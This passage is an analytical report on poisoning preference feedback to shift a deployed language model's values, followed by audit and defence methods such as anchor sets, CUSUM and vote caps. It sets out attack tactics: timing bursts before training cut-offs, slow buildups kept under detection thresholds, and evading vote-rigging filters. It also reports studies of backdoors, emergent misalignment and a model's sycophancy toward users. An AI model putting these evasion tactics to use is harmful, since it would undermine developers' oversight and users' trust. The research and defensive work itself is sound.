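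None of the poisoning experiments described here used a questionnaire like that of Mazeika and colleagues to measure a model's values before and after the attack. So although related results make it plausible that poisoned preferences can change a model's values, this has not been demonstrated.

### Tay and attacks on deployed models

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is weak evidence that users can corrupt a model's values through feedback, though people often cite it as proof. Tay would repeat a sentence if a user told it to, so some of its most notorious posts were the users' own words and required no learning. Microsoft never published enough about the system for others to separate those posts from changes in what Tay would say unprompted, and nobody measured its answers to a fixed set of questions before and after users interacted with it.

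A rater today can only approve or disapprove of text the model generated, and developers can test a new version before releasing it, as Cursor did even in its five-hour cycle. Tay does show that amusement alone can motivate people to spoil a public system, since a crowd organised to do so within hours.

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a group shifting a deployed language model by poisoning its preference ratings. The false reports to Gmail's spam filter are the closest documented attempt to manipulate a feedback channel at that scale. The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because companies rarely publish their rating data, and outsiders who noticed a change in a model's answers could not tell whether false votes or a decision by the developer caused it.

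## Do slow attacks work better than sudden ones, and do their effects last?

Under recency weighting, a gradual attack needs more false comparisons than a burst attack but changes the model less at each update. At γ = 0.95, the effects of both fade within a few dozen steps if honest users keep voting on the question and the developer trains every version from the same fixed reference model. If the developer instead trains each version from the previous one, the effects can outlast the data that caused them.

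### The price of going slowly

In the earlier example, each step in a long history has 100 honest comparisons, 70 for A and 30 for B. To bring B level with A, a group must cut A's share of the total weight from 70 to 50 per cent. The table compares four schedules for adding false comparisons to the honest ones. Its figures come from counting weighted votes, not from an experiment.

| Schedule | Steps | False comparisons | Largest fall in A's share in one step | B's highest share of new votes |
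|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single burst | 1 | 800 | 20 points | 92% |
| 100 per step | 10 | 1,000 | 3.3 points | 65% |
| 42 per step | 60 | 2,520 | 1.4 points | 51% |
| 1 in the first step, 2 in the next, and so on | 59 | 1,770 | 0.4 points | 56% |

At 42 votes per step, the attack needs about three times as many votes as the burst, because the early votes have lost most of their weight by the end. After 60 steps, the 42 votes from the first step weigh as much as two new ones. Starting small and building up takes fewer votes, since most of them arrive late enough to count. It is also harder to detect in the model. A's share never falls by more than 0.4 points in a step, and chance alone would typically move it by about 0.2.

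A group that attacks slowly can hide its effect on the model more easily than it can hide its votes. The overall result is a weighted average of the results in the individual steps, so B can't draw level unless it wins at least half of the new votes in at least one step.

In the boiling-frog attacks on network detectors, poisoning the training data gradually took less effort than poisoning it suddenly. Ordinary preference training doesn't reject unusual votes, so a slow attack on it is harder to notice but takes more effort than a sudden one.

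### Upkeep and recovery

Now suppose that the developer samples the same number of comparisons at every step, and a group supplies a constant fraction ν of them. After k steps, its weighted share is

ν × (1 − 0.95^k)

With ν at 30 per cent, the weighted share is 12 per cent after 10 steps, 19 per cent after 20 and 28.6 per cent after 60, which is just enough to put B ahead. The discount removes 5 per cent of the group's accumulated weight at every step, so by step 60 about 29 of every 30 new false votes only replace weight that earlier ones have lost.

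If the group stops, its weighted share halves every 13.5 steps as honest votes take its place. A's share of the weight rises from 50 to 60 per cent in the first 13.5 steps, and to 65 per cent after 27. With equal weights, a group that reached the same share after 1,000 steps would take another 1,000 to lose half of it. Recency weighting therefore makes a model easier to move, but the model also recovers faster once the attack stops.

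A single burst is therefore an inefficient way to keep B ahead for long. The number of false comparisons needed doubles with every extra 13.5 steps, so keeping B ahead for 45 steps takes about 8,000. A burst of 800 followed by 40 per step would do the same with 2,600 in total.

Recovery depends on new honest votes. If nobody votes on the question after the attack, the old honest votes and the false ones lose weight at the same rate, so the false votes keep the same share of the total weight. Rarely discussed topics are easy to attack and may also be slow to recover.

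### A burst just before a release

Son and colleagues train on stored data and then deploy a model that no longer changes. The effect of false votes on that model depends on their weight when data collection closes, and it lasts until the next version replaces the model.

Suppose each step is a week and the developer releases a version every 13 weeks. A burst of 800 votes in the last week before the cut-off brings B level with A for the whole life of that version. If the group had cast those votes 13 weeks earlier, the votes would have had about half the weight. Honest votes that arrive after the cut-off can correct only the next version, in which A's share would be back to 58 per cent. Until then, the developer's only quick remedy is to withdraw the release.

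To time a sudden attack, the group would need to know the cut-off date, which developers have little reason to announce. A gradual attack takes more effort but has its full effect whenever the cut-off falls. In a cycle as short as Cursor's, timing would matter much less, because developers could release a corrected version the same day.

No published experiment seems to have tested an attack timed for a release, so this is an inference from the weighting. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, does advise developers to prioritise checking the data used near the end of training, because a small amount of late data can change a model's behaviour a great deal, as its attempts to repair a model showed.

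### When in training poison does most

Neural networks learn from examples in sequence, but vote counting ignores their order. The harmful-request experiments by Souly and colleagues are the closest test of a sudden attack against a slow one. Their attack worked best when they spread the poisoned examples evenly through the training run. Examples placed at the start were mostly ineffective because the clean training that followed undid their effect.

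Very small amounts of poison, however, worked better at the start of training, where twenty examples could implant the behaviour, than at the end, where twenty were not enough. Fewer poisoned examples were needed at the end if the model had first trained on 1,000 clean examples instead of 10,000. Souly and colleagues suspect that clean training makes the behaviour harder to learn, but say they have no good explanation. If the same holds for preferences, a long history of honest data may give some protection against a small burst of poison late in training, even when the old data no longer has any weight.

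In their experiments on pretraining, the phase in which a model learns from general text, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch of training data contained more of them. They suggest that the number of separate training steps containing poison matters. If so, a burst of votes that all landed in a few batches might teach the model less per vote than the same votes spread out. Shuffling the data before training would remove that disadvantage.

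Mixing poisoned examples with more clean ones does not necessarily weaken their effect. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) trained models on 600 poisoned examples to adopt a persona when a particular name appeared. With up to 1,000 clean examples mixed in, the persona appeared at most 8.3 per cent of the time. With 20,000, it appeared 72 per cent of the time in one model and 77 per cent in another. Larger datasets also meant more training steps, which may explain part of the rise. But when the total was held at 5,000 examples, the effect was still strongest at intermediate proportions of poison. The persona almost never appeared when the clean data consisted of general instructions instead of examples resembling the poisoned ones.

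A model can learn poisoned preferences quickly. *DPOison-VL* (2026) trained models that answer questions about images on DPO comparisons, 8 per cent of which were false. On two tasks, the attack was strong by the second pass through the data and stayed strong through the fifth. Because the false comparisons remained in the data throughout, the test measured how fast the model learned them, but not how long their effect would last once they were removed.

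### Recovery depends on how the next version is made

NS-DPO refits the model from a fixed reference, so each new version depends only on that reference and the current dataset. Poisoned comparisons therefore lose their effect as they age. If people stop voting on a question, the model should eventually return to the reference's answer, because training stops long before comparisons with almost no weight can move the model away from it.

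Now suppose the developer starts each version from the last and trains only on new data. If every update moves the score gap 5 per cent of the way towards the value implied by the newest votes, older votes are again discounted exponentially, and poison again loses half its effect in 13.5 updates. But an update without votes on the question leaves the gap almost unchanged, so the poison's effect remains even if the developer deletes the false comparisons from storage.

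Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared these designs over four rounds of training, using a small language model and a larger reward model in place of human raters. They studied over-optimisation, in which a model exploits errors in its reward model and scores well while its answers get worse. When each round began from the previous round's model, a model that had gone wrong by the second round did not recover in the third or fourth, despite fresh comparisons. Restarting every round from the same original model was the most robust design. No one was attacking the system, so this is evidence about recovering from a bad round in general. Reward models trained on all the accumulated comparisons also did better than those trained only on the latest, so discarding older comparisons made them worse.

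Training each version from the last could also help a gradual attack go further than a sudden one. The evidence comes from *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), which measured the positions that models took in open-ended answers to 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. Instruction tuning largely set those positions. Training on two widely used preference datasets then changed them little, because the chosen and rejected responses usually took similar positions and differed mainly in style.

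The researchers then built comparisons for 9,453 prompts, each pairing a response that supported a position with one that opposed it. When the preferred side matched what the model already tended to say about immigration, DPO strongly amplified that tendency. When the preferred side was one the model rarely took, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward it. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the reference model changed support by no more than 2 percentage points.

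Bhatia and colleagues' result suggests how a slow campaign might work, although they weren't studying an attack and all their comparisons on a topic favoured the same side. If a developer uses the partly shifted model as the next reference, the unusual position starts with a higher probability, and another set of votes can raise it further. Over several updates, the group might reach a position that it couldn't reach in a single burst. With a fixed reference, each new campaign would start from the same probability.

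### When the model shapes the next round of votes

In a loop like the one Jackson and colleagues describe at Cursor, a successful attack also changes which answers honest users can rate afterwards.

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, work out how such a loop develops. In their model, users pick their favourites from the current version's outputs, and the next version trains on those picks. Let φ be the fraction of users who are malicious, r(x) the honest users' reward for output x, and q(x) the attackers' reward. If users choose from a very large number of outputs, each round changes the probability of x to

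new p(x) = old p(x) × [ (1 − φ) × e^(r(x)) / E(e^r) + φ × e^(q(x)) / E(e^q) ]

where E is the average over the old model's outputs. Because each round multiplies the previous probability, small advantages compound.

Suppose that, in the running example, A and B are the only possible answers, honest users favour A by 7 to 3 when both are equally common, and attackers always pick B. The loop then settles with B making up 7φ/4 of the model's answers, or all of them once φ reaches 4/7. B becomes the more common answer when φ passes 2/7, the same threshold as before. Above that threshold, the loop amplifies the attackers' influence. If they are 40 per cent of users, B settles at 70 per cent of the answers, but would get only 58 per cent of the votes in a fixed dataset.

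After the attackers leave, honest feedback can restore A only if the model still produces it sometimes. Honest choices multiply the odds of B by 3/7 in every round, so a model that gives B 70 per cent of the time returns to an even split after one round and favours A after two. If A has disappeared, honest users can't choose it, so their feedback can't bring it back. A language model seldom gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, but if A appears once in a million responses, a user who is shown two will almost never see it.

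Wei and Zhang tested their theory on an image generator trained on ten kinds of object. Simulated users preferred some kinds to others, and in each round the next version trained on 25,000 images chosen from 50,000. Reversing a carefully selected 20 per cent of the preference comparisons lowered the average reward round after round, until the generator mostly produced the kinds that users liked least. Reversing a random 20 per cent did much less harm. Adding real images pulled the output towards the original mixture of objects but not towards what users preferred, so fresh data helps only to the extent that it reflects those preferences.

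### How quickly do language models forget?

No published study seems to have followed a ratings-only attack, like the one in *LLM Hypnosis*, through later rounds of clean preference training. The available evidence comes from other kinds of training, and much of it concerns hidden triggers, so it bears only indirectly on values.

Some implanted behaviours fade. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, further training on 100,000 clean examples reduced the trigger's success rate almost to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. Backdoors planted in pretraining faded more slowly. After five poisoned batches near the end of a 143,000-batch run, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop took many more steps than the last. The model also soon stopped reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger, which would make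 the backdoor harder to find.

Other behaviours survive all the training that normally follows. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a harmful behaviour by poisoning 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text, then gave the models clean post-training. In a model with 4 billion parameters, the behaviour appeared at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0 per cent of triggered prompts after instruction tuning, 91.3 per cent after DPO and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the figure after reinforcement learning was only 13.1 per cent. The clean preference data contained nothing that contradicted the hidden behaviour, so it put little pressure on the models to lose it.

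In an experiment from *Thought-Transfer* (2026), an attack that used poisoned reasoning examples survived three more passes of training on clean data. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a trigger designed to last, which kept its full effect on a mathematics task after further training. An attacker who can only rate responses couldn't design poison this precisely.

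Research on emergent misalignment, the general bad behaviour that Betley and colleagues produced by training models on insecure code, is closer to the question of values. OpenAI's researchers retrained a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned in this way. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Some kinds of misbehaviour also remained above their original level after longer training.

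Such quick recoveries may be less solid than they look. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples seemed to repair the model and protect it from the second round of risky advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again.

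A model can also pass the usual tests but still show the behaviour on a narrower set of prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could then appear well behaved on ordinary questions but still give misaligned answers when a prompt asked for a code-like format. If poisoned preferences behave the same way, later honest feedback could correct a model's answers to common questions but leave the attackers' influence on prompts like the ones they used.

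## Can an audit tell an attack from a real change in preferences?

An audit can show that a model has changed, and often which feedback changed it. But the preference comparisons alone can't always show whether that feedback came from an attack or a real change in preferences. To tell the difference, an auditor needs either information from outside the dataset or a rule the developer set in advance about which of the model's values may change.

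### Why the comparisons alone may not be enough

Suppose an auditor has only the prompts, the responses, the choices and their dates, and the attackers vote exactly as people with different preferences would. A new group of users who honestly prefer B could then produce the same records with the same probability, so no test that uses only those records can distinguish the two cases. A test that raises an alarm in 90 per cent of such attacks also raises one in 90 per cent of such honest changes.

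This conclusion depends on the attackers voting just as honest newcomers would, and many attackers won't. A real change in public opinion rarely adds 800 votes to a step that usually has 100, or produces hundreds of copies of one prompt. When attacks and honest changes leave different records, a test can do better than chance, but its detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of records. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.1, a test with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent catches at most 15 per cent of attacks.

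Attackers can reduce that distance by building up their votes slowly, but they then need more votes. In the earlier example, a slow buildup took 1,770 votes, compared with 800 in a burst. Screening for bursts therefore roughly doubles the number of votes an attack needs but doesn't prevent it.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) describes the same problem for data in general. If half of a dataset is real, and the fake half has the same shape but a different average, no method can tell which average is right. A method can still produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one close to the truth, and a small verified sample is then enough to choose among them. The number of verified examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. However, the final answer can be no more accurate than the best candidate on the list, and *High-Accuracy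 List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier methods produced only rough candidates.

For preference data, the verified sample could be a survey. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether 70 per cent of users still prefer A or users are now evenly split. The developer asks 100 randomly chosen users and concludes that opinion hasn't moved if at least 60 pick A. This rule is wrong about 3 per cent of the time if users are evenly split, and about 1 per cent of the time if 70 per cent still prefer A. The survey works because people who flood the feedback channel can't choose who takes part in it. Surveying users about every topic would be expensive, so surveys are most useful for checking a change that another method has flagged.

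Information about the raters can also help. If 800 votes came from 40 people, or from accounts that were all opened on the same afternoon, the auditor has evidence of an attack beyond what the comparisons contain. A determined group can get around this check by recruiting real people with old accounts.

A developer can also decide beforehand that some values shouldn't follow the votes. For example, the developer can reject any version of the model that has become more willing to help with fraud, without finding out who caused the change. Such a rule also blocks real changes in preferences, so it suits only a limited set of values.

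### When real users campaign together

The hardest case involves no deception. Suppose 1,000 people who honestly prefer B organise in public and cast one vote each, 100 per step for ten steps. At γ = 0.95, their votes are enough to bring B level with A in the running example. If the product has a million users, the campaigners are 0.1 per cent of them.

An identity check finds nothing wrong, because every account belongs to a real person with a sincere view. But a survey shows that most users still prefer A, so the votes no longer represent users as a whole. Whether the campaign counts as an attack depends on what the feedback is for. If the developer uses votes to estimate what users in general prefer, the campaign has biased the estimate, but if votes are a way for users to ask for changes, the campaigners have used them as intended.

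The majority view in a survey isn't always the right guide either. People with a particular disability might campaign because the model's answers about it are condescending. Most users have never asked about that disability, and a random sample of 100 might include nobody affected by it.

The developer therefore has to settle whose preferences count on which questions, preferably before any campaign begins, since a rule written afterwards will look like a verdict on the campaigners. An open campaign is easier to deal with than a secret one because the campaigners explain what they want. The developer can consider the request on its merits without treating 1,000 coordinated votes as 1,000 independent signs that opinion has shifted.

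### Detectors that assume what an attack looks like

Some researchers have tried to separate hostile from genuine change using the data alone. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, distinguish two kinds of attack that fake or disrupt "concept drift", a change over time in the pattern a model has to learn. In an instance-based attack, the attacker scatters individual false records through the data, which can slow or exaggerate the response to a real change. In a concept-based attack, the false records form a consistent pattern, so they can pass for a real change or cancel one out. A group of raters who all choose B is closer to a concept-based attack.

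Korycki and Krawczyk's detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns a compressed description of recent data. The network reconstructs each new batch of records, and the detector tracks the trend in its errors. If the earlier trend stops helping to predict the next one, the detector signals a drift, and the system trains a new classifier. They added two protections against poison. One reduces the influence of extreme records on the network's training, and the other switches off inputs that a built-in model of noise identifies as corrupted.

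The tests used 12 data streams, six artificial and six real, with 1 million to 9.6 million records each. The instance-based test gave wrong labels to 5 to 25 per cent of the records, and the concept-based test inserted 10 to 100 false patterns of 250 records each. The new detector beat five existing ones on every stream in both tests. Under the concept-based attacks, the classifiers paired with the existing detectors ended up doing worse than random guessing. The new detector also stayed ahead when only 5 to 30 per cent of the records had labels. Limiting extreme records helped more against scattered wrong labels, while the noise model helped more against false patterns.

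The size of the advantage is hard to judge from the paper's robustness score. The formula measures how much an attack reduces accuracy, so lower scores should be better, but the tables rank higher scores as better. The separate accuracy results do support the ranking.

A bigger limitation is that the attacks were small and brief. Even 100 false patterns amount to only 25,000 records, or 2.5 per cent of the shortest streams. Korycki and Krawczyk expect a real drift to become more and more common in the data, while attacks come and go and usually supply a small part of it. This assumption avoids the problem of identical records only when attackers behave that way. A group that supplied 30 per cent of the votes for 60 steps would look like a real drift. The results show that a detector can learn to ignore short disturbances, which would help against a burst, but they don't show that it can recognise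 hostile intent.

*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) suggests another clue, which is that attackers choose their data to exploit the current model's weaknesses. Most drift detectors treat changes in the data as independent of the model. The paper concerns attempts to evade a classifier, not to poison its training, but the idea might also apply to poisoning. The attackers in *LLM Hypnosis* had to look for prompts on which the model was nearly undecided, so an auditor could check whether a shift in votes is concentrated on such prompts and moves to new ones after each release. Honest users also react to what a new version does, so this pattern would be a reason to investigate, not proof of an attack. Neither detector paper tests preference comparisons.

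### How a drift audit works

A drift audit starts from the model's behaviour and turns to the feedback only when something has changed. One workable procedure has five steps:

1. The developer writes an anchor set, keeps it out of training and doesn't show it to raters. For privacy, it might contain 200 dilemmas in several wordings, with the options in both orders, and some open-ended requests.
2. The developer approves one version of the model as the baseline and records its score on each topic.
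3. Before each release, the developer runs the candidate on the same set and compares it with the baseline.
4. If a score crosses a limit, the auditor breaks down the recent feedback on that topic by source, account age and date, and investigates any group that stands out.
5. The developer releases the candidate, retrains it without the suspect feedback, or goes back to an approved version.

Breaking votes down by account age can change how a shift looks. Suppose A's share of recent votes on a question has dropped from 70 to 49 per cent. Of the 1,000 recent votes, 600 came from accounts more than a year old, and 69 per cent of those chose A. The other 400 came from accounts less than a month old, and only 20 per cent of those chose A. Established users have hardly changed their minds, and almost the whole shift comes from new accounts.

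To check whether those accounts also changed the model, the developer can train a second candidate without their votes and see whether the score on the anchor set recovers. Even if it does, the new accounts could belong to attackers or to schoolteachers who have just started using the product. The developer might be able to tell which by surveying schoolteachers, or by checking whether the preferences of paid raters, who are recruited separately, have moved in the same direction.

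This check is simple if every version starts from the same fixed reference model. Otherwise, the developer has to retrain from a version that predates the suspect accounts.

### Why the choice of baseline matters

Suppose a model's score on privacy questions falls by 0.5 points with each release. A developer who compares each version only with the previous one, and allows losses of up to 2 points, will pass every release. A developer who allows a total loss of up to 3 points from a fixed baseline will catch the decline at the seventh release, when the loss reaches 3.5 points.

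Regulators face a similar problem with medical software. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates a company that keeps submitting new versions of a diagnostic program. Each version was 2.5 percentage points worse on one measure of accuracy and 1.25 points better on another, and the company alternated which measure got worse. The rules allowed a loss of up to 5 points on one measure if the other improved. When the rules compared each version only with the last approved one, both measures ended up well below their starting values. Drug-trial researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep.

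Comparing each version only with the original caused a different problem, because a version could lose most of the gains and still be acceptable next to the original. In another simulation, where the program improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better, this rule did about as badly as approving everything. The rules that controlled bio-creep required each new version to pass a comparison with every version already approved.

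Those simulations assumed that the patients and the data stayed the same. Feng and colleagues warn that if the ranking of the versions changes often, even defining a bad approval becomes difficult. Changing preferences can cause the ranking to change in this way. A strict baseline therefore suits values the developer has decided to protect, but it would wrongly penalise a model for keeping up with taste in, say, answer length. If the developer later wants a protected value to change, it should openly approve a new answer, so that the baseline doesn't shift with each release.

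### Adding up small losses

The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, is a standard way to detect a small but persistent change. Let x_t be the number of points the model loses at release t, with a gain counting as negative. Starting from S_0 = 0, the auditor calculates

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k is the loss per release that the auditor is willing to ignore. Because the sum can't fall below zero, a long run of gains doesn't build up credit for later losses.

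With an allowance of 0.2 and a threshold of 1.5, a steady loss of 0.5 adds 0.3 to the sum each time:

| Release | Loss since last release | Total loss from baseline | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.8 (alarm) |
| 7 | 0.5 | 3.5 (limit breached) | 2.1 |

CUSUM raises the alarm one release before the baseline limit does. The difference is larger if the model improved first. After a gain of 4 points, a model losing 0.5 points per release would not breach the baseline limit until the fifteenth release, but CUSUM would still raise an alarm at the sixth.

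The baseline limit is still useful because a loss of 0.2 points or less per release never triggers this CUSUM. At exactly 0.2 points per release, the total loss passes the 3-point baseline limit at the sixteenth release. An attacker who knew the CUSUM's allowance could keep each loss just below it, which is a good reason to use both rules and keep their settings private.

### How small a change can an anchor set detect?

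These rules assume exact scores, but a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured this variation by running every version of the models twice. One part of the test set had 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings, which checked whether a model would turn down resources or powers that its task didn't require. The two runs typically differed by about 3 points, though the difference was statistically significant for only two of the 40 versions, about as many as chance would produce.

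With 30 questions, Kaplan had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of about 3 points when a model gave the approved answer about 95 per cent of the time. When models gave it less often, the change had to be between 6.5 and 11 points to have the same chance of being detected. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions. By the same rule, detecting a half-point loss in a single release would take about 1,200 questions even in the most favourable conditions. With only 30, chance alone would push the CUSUM above 1.5 at the first release about 7 per cent of the time. A developer with a small anchor set therefore needs a higher threshold, which lets a gradual attacker change the model more before the audit detects it. A better automated judge wouldn't help much, since most of the variation came from the models' own answers.

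Kaplan then deliberately changed two small open models by training them on 6,000 medical answers, some of them subtly harmful. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before answering. When three quarters of the training answers were harmful and reasoning was on, its score on the self-interest questions was only 1.2 points lower than after training on correct answers, which was within the noise. With reasoning off, it scored 30 points lower. A few hundred tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the change, so an auditor should run the anchor set both ways, especially if some users turn reasoning off to save time or money. Kaplan trained the models on written answers, so the experiment doesn't show that ratings would have the same effect.

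An auditor's conclusion also depends on which model serves as the baseline. Training on correct medical answers alone lowered the other model's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 points (Llama 3.1 8B). An auditor who compared a poisoned version only with the original might attribute that drop to the poison. Kaplan avoided this error by comparing the poisoned version with one trained on the same amount of correct advice. A developer could do something similar by training a second candidate on an equal number of preference comparisons from trusted raters.

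Averages can hide a change as well. In a preliminary test of seven traits, the overall score didn't move, although two traits shifted clearly. A group that wants to change one value would leave most scores on a broad test unchanged, so the limits need to apply to each topic separately. But the more topics there are, the more often one of them will cross its limit by chance.

### Auditing a model from the outside

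Outside auditors usually can't see the feedback, and they may not know when a model has changed. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran the same audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. Models from different companies decided whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, while Facchini varied the founder's name and university. Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same service a year later.

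GPT-4.1's overall pattern of bias had changed significantly by then. The advantage for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth, and an advantage for French names had disappeared. When Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, the results differed little, which suggests that the change over the year was more than noise. But none of the nine effects had changed significantly individually under the strictest analysis. Facchini also could not tell whether OpenAI had replaced the model or only altered how it ran. An outside audit like this can show that answers have changed, but it falls far short of showing that poisoned feedback caused the change.

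A bias can also persist in a different form. Among founders who received money, DeepSeek's older model gave those from elite universities about €30,000 more on average, while its successor gave them only about €9,000 more. But the gap in the chance of receiving any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who tracked only the amounts would have reported an improvement. An anchor set should therefore measure the same value in several ways, such as a forced choice and open-ended advice.

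Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes instead of on fixed dates, and recording the model version with every response. For a system like Cursor's, that could mean an audit every few hours, which would have to be largely automatic.

### A harmful change without an attacker

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how an audit can fail when it doesn't measure the value that changes. The updated model flattered users (sycophancy), encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change in the update, including a new reward based on users' ratings, had looked beneficial by itself.

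Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, and A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares the results. Both generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could confirm their impression. It decided to release the update because the users who had tried the model liked it.

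The A/B tests were less independent of the new reward than they seemed. They measured usage, users' choices between versions, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward used the same kind of rating. A model trained partly to win users' approval could be expected to do well on a test of approval. Similarly, a developer who checks for poisoning by asking whether raters like the new version may only be measuring how well the attack worked.

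The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Looking for suspicious accounts would not have prevented this, since nobody had organised the ratings. A survey might even have supported the update. The clearest reason to reject it was that OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no test to enforce this. It could have used an anchor set that included questions in which a user proposes a bad plan, and measured how often each version of the model endorsed the plan.

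OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Short-term feedback differs from recent feedback, because a year-old thumbs-up can also record a momentary reaction. But long-term satisfaction takes time to observe, so the newest feedback, which recency weighting favours, contains the least evidence of it.

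OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give expert testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some versions early, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

More recent information is less specific about feedback. The Hungarian technology site PCWPlus reported in October 2026, in *Egy korszak véget ér*, that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on getting ChatGPT to disagree with users when the facts warrant it. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how much weight user ratings now carry in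 training, or how it checks them for coordinated voting.

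## Which defences limit the damage, and what do they cost?

Limiting how much a model can change in each release makes a burst attack harder, with almost no downside for honest users. A patient group with many accounts is harder to stop, because most defences that make a model less responsive to the group's votes also make it less responsive to real changes in preferences.

### Before feedback reaches the dataset

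In the running example, each step adds 100 honest comparisons, 70 favouring response A and 30 favouring B. At γ = 0.95, a burst of 800 false comparisons favouring B is enough to tie it with A. If the developer sets no limit per account, one person with a script could submit all 800.

Suppose the developer accepts at most two comparisons per account in each step. Fifty occasional users submit one honest comparison each and five enthusiasts submit ten each, so the cap cuts the honest total from 100 to 60 per step. Attackers then need only 480 false comparisons, but they need 240 accounts to submit them.

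Attackers need far fewer accounts if they spread their votes over many steps. Twenty-four accounts that vote twice in each of 14 steps have the same effect as 240 accounts in a single step. A cap on votes per account should therefore cover a period about as long as the effective memory, which is 20 steps here. However, this discards even more votes from enthusiasts, who may be the only people voting on a specialised subject.

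Caps work only if attackers can't open accounts freely. Some evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models by asking visitors to choose between two unnamed models' answers. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tests ways to raise a chosen model's ranking. In the simplest, the attacker votes for that model whenever it appears and otherwise abstains or declares a tie. A check for repeated identical votes catches this, but the attacker can avoid it by voting at random in the other comparisons. A search for users with unusual voting patterns catches the random voters too, though it works less well against an attacker who spreads votes over several accounts.

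The researchers also filtered votes using the models' usual win rates against each other. Strategies that manipulated every comparison, whether or not the chosen model took part, still raised that model by more than six places. Such a filter would suit recency-weighted training badly anyway, because honest votes also contradict the old win rates when preferences change.

Another defence is to give established raters more weight. If votes from accounts less than a month old count for a tenth as much, and the honest votes come from older accounts, an attacker using new accounts needs 8,000 false comparisons instead of 800. Attackers can avoid this by opening their accounts early. The weighting also takes away most of the influence of genuine newcomers. In the earlier audit example, new accounts mostly chose B. If those newcomers are genuine, A's true share is 49 per cent, but the weighted estimate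 would be 66 per cent.

The developer can also choose raters at random instead of waiting for volunteers. If 800 of a million users are attackers, a panel of 100 includes at least one attacker about one time in 13. To make up 2/7 of an average panel, attackers would need 400,000 fake accounts alongside a million real ones. But with a panel of 100 for each of 1,000 questions, the developer must collect 100,000 answers at every step, from people who may have no personal interest in most of the questions.

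A delay before feedback counts gives the developer time to find an attack, but it doesn't change the number of false votes the attack needs, because honest votes wait just as long. The model also falls behind its users by the length of the delay. This is a bigger problem for a loop like Cursor's, which needs reactions to the current version. After a one-day delay, the feedback would concern a version four or five releases old.

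### Discarding the comparisons that could do most harm

Some false labels will get past any screening. In their October 2026 work on robust DPO, Yang and colleagues limit the effect of such labels without trying to identify them. Their Trim-K method has three steps:

1. The developer chooses K, an upper limit on the number of labels that attackers may have reversed.
2. Each comparison gets a score, β‖Δψ‖, which is the amount by which reversing its label would shift the gradient. The score is the same whichever response the label favours, so attackers can't alter it by reversing the label.
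3. The developer removes the K comparisons with the highest scores and trains on the rest.

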